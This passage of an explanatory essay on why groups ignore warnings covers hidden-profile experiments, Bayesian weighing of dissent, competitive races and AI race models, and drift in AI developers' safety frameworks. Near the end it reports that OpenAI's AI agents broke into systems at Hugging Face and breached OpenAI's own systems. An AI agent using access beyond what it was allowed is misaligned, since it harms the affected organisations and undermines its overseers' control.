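Each member of a split group knew two good things about A that nobody else knew. If all four had mentioned theirs, everyone would have known all eight. The researchers had even told participants that their information might differ.

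Of the groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with seven of the 38 split groups (18 per cent). In the version shown in the table, support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. After the discussion, students in the split groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of the students had known from the start, but hardly any more of the facts against the winner.

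Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People argue for the candidate they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. The second would apply even if nobody had a preference. Suppose all ten members of a climbing club know it has gone three years without an accident, and five of them have each felt a different anchor shift under their weight. If each person who knows something has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it at a meeting, the clean record will come up at 89 per cent of meetings, but all five loose anchors will come up at only about one in 3,000. Each of the five goes home thinking of a single odd incident, although together they had good evidence that something was wrong.

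In a second version of the experiment, Stasser and Titus divided the members' initial support between B and C. The disagreement did not bring out more facts about A, although they had expected it to. All seven split groups that chose A had, by chance, started with at least two members who favoured A, so having an ally seems to have mattered here, as it did for Asch's students.

The groups also took account of new facts when somebody raised them. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount they discussed the other facts affected how well they chose.

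In a large organisation, the person who knows a crucial fact may not be at the meeting. The management researcher Ethan Burris maps who talks to whom at work. He says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) that managers on the edge of these networks rely on others to tell them what is going on and may miss important information altogether.

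### One measurement against nine opinions

Suppose Ana does speak, and everybody listens. She has tested the anchors with a gauge, and the result suggests they are dangerous. The other nine members have only a general impression that the anchors are safe. The club votes, and Ana loses nine to one.

The vote gives a measurement the same weight as an impression. Suppose the gauge is right 95 per cent of the time and each impression 55 per cent of the time, and that before anyone looked, the anchors were as likely to be dangerous as safe. By Bayes' rule, the gauge's warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each impression of safety divides them by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Nine such impressions, if the members formed them independently, divide the odds by about 6.1. The odds are then still roughly 3 to 1 that the anchors are dangerous, although 90 per cent of the club voted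 that they were safe.

The nine impressions are unlikely to be independent. If all of them come from the club's clean record, they amount to one impression, and the odds of danger are nearly 16 to 1. Each member may be honest about what they think, but a show of hands records only which way they lean, not why.

Sometimes the nine are right. Ana's gauge would have to be right more than 86 per cent of the time to outweigh nine independent impressions. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, the odds favour safety by about 3 to 2. The club has to ask how good the gauge is, because it can't tell which case it is in by counting votes.

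### How groups treat someone who keeps objecting

Someone whose warning is outvoted can drop the subject or keep raising it. In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter published an experiment on how groups treat a member who keeps disagreeing. He set up discussion clubs and planted accomplices in them. One accomplice opposed the group's opinion throughout, one started out opposed but let the others persuade him, and one agreed from the beginning. Members at first directed many of their remarks to the one who held out. When later asked whom they would remove if the club became smaller, they tended to choose him. They also tended to give him the dullest committee work. They treated the one who had changed his mind much like any other member.

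The result has held up only in part. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication* records one replication, published in 2014. Members again voted against the person who held out, but the effect was smaller, and they did not give that person worse jobs. Schachter's clubs were also discussing a matter of opinion, what to do with a young delinquent. People may be more patient with someone who has a measurement to support a warning.

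Managers have their own reasons to dislike objections. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes three studies, published by Burris in 2012, that compared employees who challenged existing policies with employees who spoke up in support of them. Across 281 restaurants, employees who challenged policies got worse performance ratings. People who are bad at their jobs may have more to complain about, so Burris also asked 45 business students and working professionals to play the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four students ran an imaginary bookshop chain, and their leaders also gave lower ratings to those who challenged them.

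Employees therefore have some reason to think that speaking up could hurt them. But Burris compared challengers with supporters, so the comparison doesn't show how challengers fare relative to people who say nothing. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that earlier research had also found good outcomes from speaking up.

If a manager discounts a warning because the warner seems disloyal, this can hurt the warner's career and also lead the group to ignore a real danger. Someone who dislikes the club can still be right that an anchor won't hold. Everyone else at the meeting also sees how the manager reacts, and some of them may have had an anchor shift too and may now be less willing to report it.

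### Five quiet years

Even someone whom everyone respects and believes may wait years for the event they warned about. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant correctly says that an old tank has a 5 per cent chance of bursting each year. The chance of five years without a burst is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, and the chance of ten is 60 per cent. It takes 14 years for a burst to become more likely than not, and the engineer may have retired by then.

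So in about three cases out of four, an engineer who was entirely right will look mistaken after five years. Five years without an accident, like the shuttle's first 24 flights, are only weak evidence of safety. If the plant's managers began with even odds that the engineer was right or the tank perfectly sound, their belief in the warning should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent.

Few people remember the number, though. They remember that the engineer said the tank would burst. If the managers took this to mean an even chance of a burst each year, five quiet years would have only a 3 per cent chance of happening if the warning was right, and their belief in it should fall from 50 per cent to 3 per cent. Their reasoning would be sound, but the engineer never said the chance was even.

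This affects how much the managers learn from the engineer's next warning, which might be about a crack in a different tank. Suppose they think the engineer is either a good judge, who warns of 95 per cent of real dangers and 5 per cent of harmless faults, or an alarmist, who warns of everything. If they think the two equally likely, the new warning should multiply the odds that the crack is dangerous by about 1.9. If the quiet years have lowered the chance they give to "good judge" to 44 per cent, the warning should still multiply the odds by 1.7. If that chance has fallen to 3 per cent, the warning barely changes the odds, multiplying them by only 1.03.

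The engineer can easily make things worse. After three years of being ignored, the engineer may be tempted to say that the tank will burst this winter, and a quiet winter is then real evidence against the engineer. Vaguer language doesn't help, because listeners put their own number on the risk. A similar problem arises if the managers heed the warning and replace the tank. The old tank never bursts, so people see only the bill for the new one.

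### Why groups ignore most warnings

The managers also have good reason not to stop for every objection, because almost any proposal worries somebody. If each of ten committee members mistakenly objects to one harmless proposal in ten, independently of the others, 65 per cent of harmless proposals will draw at least one objection. With thirty members, the figure is 96 per cent. If a single objection were enough to stop a proposal, either committee would block most harmless proposals.

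Suppose that 20 proposals in every 1,000 are dangerous, and that somebody on the committee of ten objects to all of them. Somebody will also object to about 638 of the 980 harmless ones. A chairman who dismisses every objection will therefore be right 97 per cent of the time, and will come to see dismissing them as good judgement.

Better evidence makes false alarms less common but does not eliminate them. If 20 out of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, a test that flags 95 per cent of dangerous proposals and 5 per cent of harmless ones will flag 19 dangerous proposals and 49 harmless ones. About 72 per cent of its warnings will be false alarms because most proposals are harmless.

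False alarms waste time and money, and may also make people less willing to respond. Grace collected a month's worth of posts from people who were ignoring a fire alarm as they wrote, in places including an airport and a hospital. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals. These anecdotes show that people ignore alarms, but not how often, or whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

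A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Acting makes sense when the chance of harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the burden of acting. An objection that is right 3 per cent of the time is worth acting on if the harm would be more than 33 times as bad as the burden of responding. For the test, which is right 28 per cent of the time, the harm need be only about four times as bad. Groups go wrong when they treat cancelling a project and ignoring the objection as the only two choices, because a weak objection that may not justify cancelling can easily justify ten minutes with a gauge when somebody could die.

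### What makes a warning informative

A warning is informative only to the extent that the warner would have kept quiet if there had been no danger. An objection from a member who has approved forty changes therefore deserves a hearing, while one from a member who objects to everything gives the club no information, even when it is correct. Outsiders can apply this test without understanding anchors, provided someone has kept a record of each member's approvals as well as their objections.

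How much weight a warning deserves depends partly on what the warner stands to gain or lose. A shop that sells climbing anchors profits when climbers replace theirs, even if the old ones are sound. Someone who risks their job to give a warning is probably sincere but may still be wrong. Warnings from several people are stronger evidence than a warning from one only if each person examined the risk independently.

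A warner can also help people judge the danger by predicting what else they should find if it is real, preferably something they can check soon. Suppose Ana predicts that one anchor in 20 is loose, and the club spends a few weekends testing 100 anchors chosen at random. If she is right, it should find about five loose ones, and the chance of finding none is only 0.6 per cent. The managers of the chemical plant would have to wait 100 years without an accident for equally strong evidence against a 5 per cent annual risk.

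Before it starts testing, the club should decide how many loose anchors would persuade it to bring back the check. Otherwise it may find five in a hundred, notice that nobody has fallen, and conclude that this rate is normal.

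## Why competitors continue even when they believe the warning

Suppose the secretary of Ana's club believes her completely. If the club brings back the anchor check, the secretary expects to lose forty subscriptions to the club next door, whose members climb without it. Thirty clubs have about three deaths a year between them, so a check in one club would save at most one life every ten years, and fewer if the people who leave keep using unchecked anchors. The secretary would gladly vote for a rule that bound all thirty clubs, but nobody is offering one, so the club continues without the check.

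Each club does better for itself by skipping the check, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if they all checked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The secretary faces it even without being misled by a clean record or a crowd of other climbers.

### Drift under pressure

Competitors can also reach a dangerous practice in steps too small for anyone to notice. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload people won't accept, and accidents. People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, so the work moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, much as it did under production pressure at NASA.

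A firm sees its costs every month, and its staff know every evening how tired they are. How close they are to an accident is much harder to see, because hazardous systems have backups. Rasmussen points out that neglecting one backup has no visible effect. How much one person can safely cut therefore depends on what others have already cut.

Suppose that on one climb in 200 the anchor has a fault that would kill someone. The climber who builds the anchor catches nine in ten of these faults, and so does the second person who checks it. Someone then dies once in 20,000 climbs if both are careful, and once in 2,000 if only one is. The builder starts to hurry because a second person will check, and the second person skips the check because the builder is careful. Each thinks the risk is now one in 2,000, but together they have made it one in 200, or about one death a year in a club that makes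 200 climbs a year.

Rasmussen found a similar pattern behind the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, and the crew were working under time pressure. Different people had made the decisions that led to these conditions at different times, each trying to save money in their own part of the business.

All of Rasmussen's cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often drift stops short of one. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his model into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation makes his reasoning more credible, but it doesn't show how common such drift is.

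Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and thought that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise near it. This would help the builder and the checker, but not the secretary, who can see the limit and would lose too much by being the only one to move away from it.

### The bankers who kept dancing

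Three years before the 2008 financial crisis, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) described the same bind among investment managers. Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that bankers in the 1950s and 1960s had fairly fixed salaries and little competition, so they had no reason to gamble. By 2005, investment managers' pay depended on how their returns compared with their rivals'. This tempted them to take tail risks, which pay well most of the time and very rarely cause huge losses. It also tempted them to choose the same investments as everyone else, because then they couldn't fall far behind.

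Suppose a risky strategy earns two percentage points more than a safe one in 19 years out of 20, and 50 points less in the other year. On average, it earns investors 0.6 points a year less than the safe one. But a manager who refuses to use it has an 86 per cent chance of trailing competitors who do for three years in a row, by which time many clients may have left. A manager who uses it will eventually have a terrible year, but at the same time as those competitors.

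Rajan's warning was moderate. He thought the changes in finance had made the world much better off, and that the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" was still small, though possibly greater than before. He presented the paper in August 2005 at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, celebrating the career of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* (2026) repeats a report that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the warnings misguided or luddite.

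Kohn (2005), a governor of the Federal Reserve, was more careful in his prepared reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He argued from a clean record, pointing out that industrial economies had been unusually steady for twenty years and that lending had survived the fall in share prices of 2001 to 2003. He also answered Rajan's point about incentives. Most asset managers, he said, worked for institutions that were "in the market for the long haul" and would not want to endanger their reputations for a short-term gain. He expected these institutions to design pay accordingly.

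The financial crisis counted against Kohn's view, although one crisis can't establish that managers' pay caused it. The best-known illustration of Rajan's argument came in July 2007 from Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup. He told the Financial Times that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that until then "you've got to get up and dance". The newspaper's report, reproduced in Barry Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops*, is about cheap loans for company buy-outs, although people often quote the remark as if it were about mortgages. According to CNN Money, Prince lost his job that November after $11 billion in new writedowns, and the US government later owned a third of the bank.

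Prince told the official inquiry in 2010 that Citigroup could not have stopped on its own. Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent* quotes a press account of the hearing, in which he said that the bank could not have told its bankers it was sitting out and "expect to have any people left". He also said he had asked regulators to step in. Democracy Now!'s *Fmr Citigroup Execs Appear Before Financial Crisis Panel* reports that he apologised at the same hearing that his management team "could not see the unprecedented market collapse".

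Prince seems to have understood that the buy-out boom would end, but stayed in because his rivals did. His apology suggests that he did not expect anything like the wider collapse. He made both statements after the crash, when each gave him a partial excuse. The dancing remark is better evidence because he made it beforehand. However, "complicated" is mild compared with what followed, and he may have expected only a bad year.

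### Racing to the precipice

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much danger competitors would accept if all of them understood it perfectly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model for teams that are competing to develop the first very powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
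- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the danger depends entirely on how careful the winner was. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

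Suppose three teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, with *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1. All three start at a safety level of 0.9, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01.

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/2, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9, the chance that the project succeeds, so the team gains 0.0045.
2. The team had a one-in-three chance of winning anyway, and in that case its project is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster. This costs it 0.0033.
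3. The gain is larger than the cost, so the team makes the cut. The other two follow for the same reason, and the calculation starts again from a lower level.

Teams stop gaining from further cuts when *s* reaches *µ*/(*en*), which here is two-thirds. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own level, a position called a Nash equilibrium. The three teams accept a one-in-three chance of disaster, although each knows the odds and considers disaster the worst possible result.

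The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with *µ* at 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

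More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of one another's capabilities increases the danger. When every team has this knowledge, the strongest wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second-strongest, so it takes almost none when the two are nearly level. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close.

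In some cases, adding teams can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If skill also matters a great deal, having more teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

### Rivals who can watch each other

Each team in this model chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to the others, whereas real competitors can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

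If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, because the extra profit from moving faster outweighs the danger. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A warning could therefore change what competitors do if it convinces them that the danger is large enough, but convincing them only that there is some danger may have no effect.

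Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest progress, because a firm that cheats can build a long lead before its rival finds out. Knowing a rival's strength is dangerous when a team uses it only to decide how much safety to give up, but useful when the two might hold back together and each needs to see that the other is doing so.

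Even without an agreement, one competitor's restraint can have some effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power the companies put into research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows to that pace, the others partly slow down too, and the risk falls by much less. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between one company slowing down and all three doing so is therefore more useful than the percentages.

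Han and other co-authors used a 2020 model to argue that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, but experiments with real people are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies in a two-player race. In every round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more. Players knew that the more often they chose the unsafe move, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings if they won, up to a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

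Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move, however, did predict whether a player would make an unsafe one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. Another experiment needs to confirm these patterns, because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed. In this experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

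### When the most optimistic person decides

A group can take a harmful step even if its members are not competing and all want the same thing. Suppose five laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent. That chance rises to 65 per cent with ten laboratories and 88 per cent with twenty.

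Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits. The reverse happens in a committee that blocks most harmless proposals because any member can veto them. If the five laboratories voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance of publication would fall to 0.9 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore want people in this position to give weight to the fact that others have held back.

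The curse makes it much harder for a warning to succeed. A warning that halves each laboratory's chance of error lowers the overall chance of publication only from 41 to 23 per cent. Even if it fully persuades four of the five, the fifth still has a 10 per cent chance of publishing. In a race, one actor's mistake may also lead the others to proceed, if they were willing to hold back only as long as everyone did.

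### Is the race real?

Reputation is a poor safeguard when the harm is rare, because a careful company pays for its precautions every year and has nothing visible to show for them. The most natural objection is still Kohn's, that a company selling unsafe products should lose its customers, so competition ought to make it more careful. This works well for airlines, whose passengers hear about every crash and can fly with someone else. But if a disaster would hit everyone, there may be no safer competitor for customers to turn to. The teams in the precipice model cut their precautions even though they already count a disaster as a total loss.

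Talk of a race may also help to create one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier work with a similar concern, including a 2019 paper in which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worried that competition could undermine cooperation on responsible AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, two firms that would both have held back start racing because each has heard that the other will. Some AI companies have written a version of this expectation into their safety rules, which let them relax a precaution if a rival does not take it.

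"Others will do it anyway" is also a convenient belief. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bare version of the argument. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the disaster cancels out when a developer compares racing with stopping, so only the fear of losing affects the choice.

Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100 if no disaster happens, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that means a loss of 1,000 for each of them. If both race, each can expect −160. If one stops and the other carries on with the same chance of disaster, the one that stopped can expect −200. Racing is therefore better by 40, and this would be true even if the disaster were a hundred times worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a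 double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

But the disaster cancels out of the comparison only if stopping does not reduce its probability. In this example, stopping is the better choice if it lowers the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to below 16. If the loss from the disaster were 10,000, a reduction of just over 0.4 percentage points would be enough. The worse the disaster, the smaller the reduction needed to justify stopping. Developers who say that others will do it anyway should therefore be able to say how much their own stopping would reduce the risk, and why they think the reduction is so close to zero.

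### Telling a race from social proof

A competitor who believes a warning but carries on under competitive pressure can look just like someone who carries on because others do. If a respected rival stops because of the danger, both are likely to slow down, the first because there is less competition and the second because a reassuring example is gone. Some other events should affect them differently.

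| What happens | A competitor who believes the warning | Someone who relies on social proof |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence confirms the danger, but rivals carry on | Carries on | Reconsiders |
| A rival closes for reasons unrelated to safety | Becomes more careful | Carries on |
| Someone offers a rule that binds everybody | Supports it | Sees no need for it |

By this test, the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were probably not relying on social proof. They already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the danger from an opponent's unsafe move. Prince's request for regulation, if he made it as he described, also suggests a race rather than social proof.

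Support for a rule is weaker evidence of belief in the warning when the supporter risks nothing by giving it, as when an executive praises a law that has no chance of passing. It can also be self-serving. AI leaders have called for slower development, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Ana could get better evidence by asking each club to sign a binding promise to bring back the check and accept inspections once twenty-five of the thirty clubs have signed. A club that is only afraid of losing members to its neighbours has little reason to refuse, while one that thinks its anchors are fine will not want the inspections.

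## Have AI developers' safety standards drifted?

Frontier developers are easier to check for drift than most organisations because they publish their rules. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a year. Comparing a framework with its earlier versions shows whether the company has dropped a safeguard it once required.

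In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers are prone to the same kind of drift that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identified four mechanisms in AI development: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened outside oversight.

### Four mechanisms

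Under production pressure, managers come to see safety work as a delay. A test may hold up a release, and a red-team exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave, may reveal a problem that blocks a product. Barkett and colleagues support this claim mostly with general writing about the AI race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is better evidence, because in it the company itself concedes that safety work sometimes requires sacrifices and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

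False assurance arises when a model passes its tests, goes on sale and causes no disaster, because both the model and the tests then look sound. Barkett and colleagues think each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. But some of Anthropic's risk assessments have become less reassuring. In February 2026 the company wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. NASA's managers, by contrast, had made more reassuring assessments as the damage to their seals got worse.

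Barkett and colleagues see structural secrecy in the way AI companies separate safety researchers, product teams and executives, who have different information and incentives. A researcher's concern may never reach the person who decides on a release. They base this on public statements by researchers who resigned. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier. This may be an example of structural secrecy if someone knew about the gap and failed to pass it on, but if nobody knew, it was an ordinary technical failure.

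Oversight of AI companies resembles the oversight of Boeing. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed. President Trump's administration wants AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

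AI companies choose what outside reviewers see. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI limited the review to about a week of events and excluded a separate, longer breach of its own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such reviewers have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

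The Boeing comparison is inexact, though. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and delegated much of it to the company. Nobody outside the AI companies has had comparable authority over frontier models, so oversight of them has been weak from the start rather than weakening over time.

### A test for drift

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full record of a drift exists only after the disaster, and what they see in AI companies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. Faults in AI models are harder to inspect than a burnt O-ring. AI developers also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that this knowledge is enough. They also acknowledge that they partly treat companies and governments as one group, although their incentives differ.

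They propose a test but leave it for others to run. If a company is learning, revisions to its safety standards should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about what rivals do should become more entrenched.

The table lists the main revisions at three companies from October 2024 to July 2026 and the reasons each company gave. The Anthropic entries come from its policy documents and its dated list of versions (Anthropic, 2026).

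| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of every three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Three months left too little time for thorough tests; such AI could bring risks faster than anyone could assess them |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Some precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt them | They protect society only if all developers take them |
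| March 2025 | Anthropic | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security against theft of models need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the dangers in question did not depend on theft |
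| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale | Experience with earlier versions, and new research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do; new public risk reports | One company's pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | At least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is highly sensitive, and the company has grown |

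The record partly fits both learning and normalisation. Companies added thresholds for dangers that their first frameworks had missed, as expected if they were learning. But within about a year all three also made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals did, as Barkett and colleagues expect of normalisation.

The plainest clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where the company wrote that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far one release could lower OpenAI's standards, but they do not prevent a series of small reductions, because each company can compare itself with the last one to relax its standards.

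Other changes followed neither new safety evidence nor a rival's move. Before the October 2024 revision, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests to six months. Changing a rule after breaking it looks bad, but the rule may not have suited the work, like the one British Rail's shunters broke. Anthropic argued that testing so often made the tests worse. The May 2025 change is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. Its reasoning about insiders may be correct, but it is suspicious that Anthropic reached that conclusion just as it had to meet the standard.

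The timing of a revision to a company's safety standards will rarely be enough to show what prompted it. If rivals released important models at random, about once a month on average, 63 per cent of possible revision dates would fall within a month after a release. Safety incidents have also become frequent, so a revision may follow both a release and an incident. Companies' stated reasons help, but they may be selective. The best evidence would be internal drafts and minutes of the kind that Vaughan found in the National Archives.

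### The end of the unconditional pause

The February 2026 revision matters most because it removed the commitment Anthropic's framework was best known for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

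Anthropic's new policy lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others that a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards planned for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security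 agencies.

The first and third reasons come at least partly from experience, since the company had implemented an earlier set of safeguards at reasonable cost and then looked at what the next set would require. The second is about politics and competition. Executives were blunter with journalists. According to Semafor, one told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

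This revision therefore leans towards normalisation on the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, but it fits Vaughan's account badly. NASA's managers thought the joint was safe, whereas Anthropic published a list of precautions it considers necessary for the industry and stated that it might not take them all. Anthropic's position is closer to that of the club secretary who believes Ana but fears losing forty subscriptions. The test has only two categories, learning and normalisation, and neither describes a competitor that lowers a standard while still believing in it.

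The argument for the change also has the same weakness as every argument that others will do it anyway. Anthropic wrote that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It did not estimate how much danger its own pause would remove, or how much staying at the frontier would add by pushing others to go faster.

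Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its rivals. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety. Conditional promises like these could help clubs bring back the anchor check together. But each club would need to see which others had signed, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. In a revision that April, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider" doing so.

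Critics were less interested in whether Anthropic had drifted or been forced to change its policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no such commitment from an AI company was worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it ever had to act on it.

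Companies may also influence one another. Anthropic hoped its first framework would start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon afterwards. If companies copy one another's precautions, they can also copy the exceptions. A new employee at any of the three today finds that making safeguards depend on what rivals do is standard practice in the industry.

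### Low risk, for now

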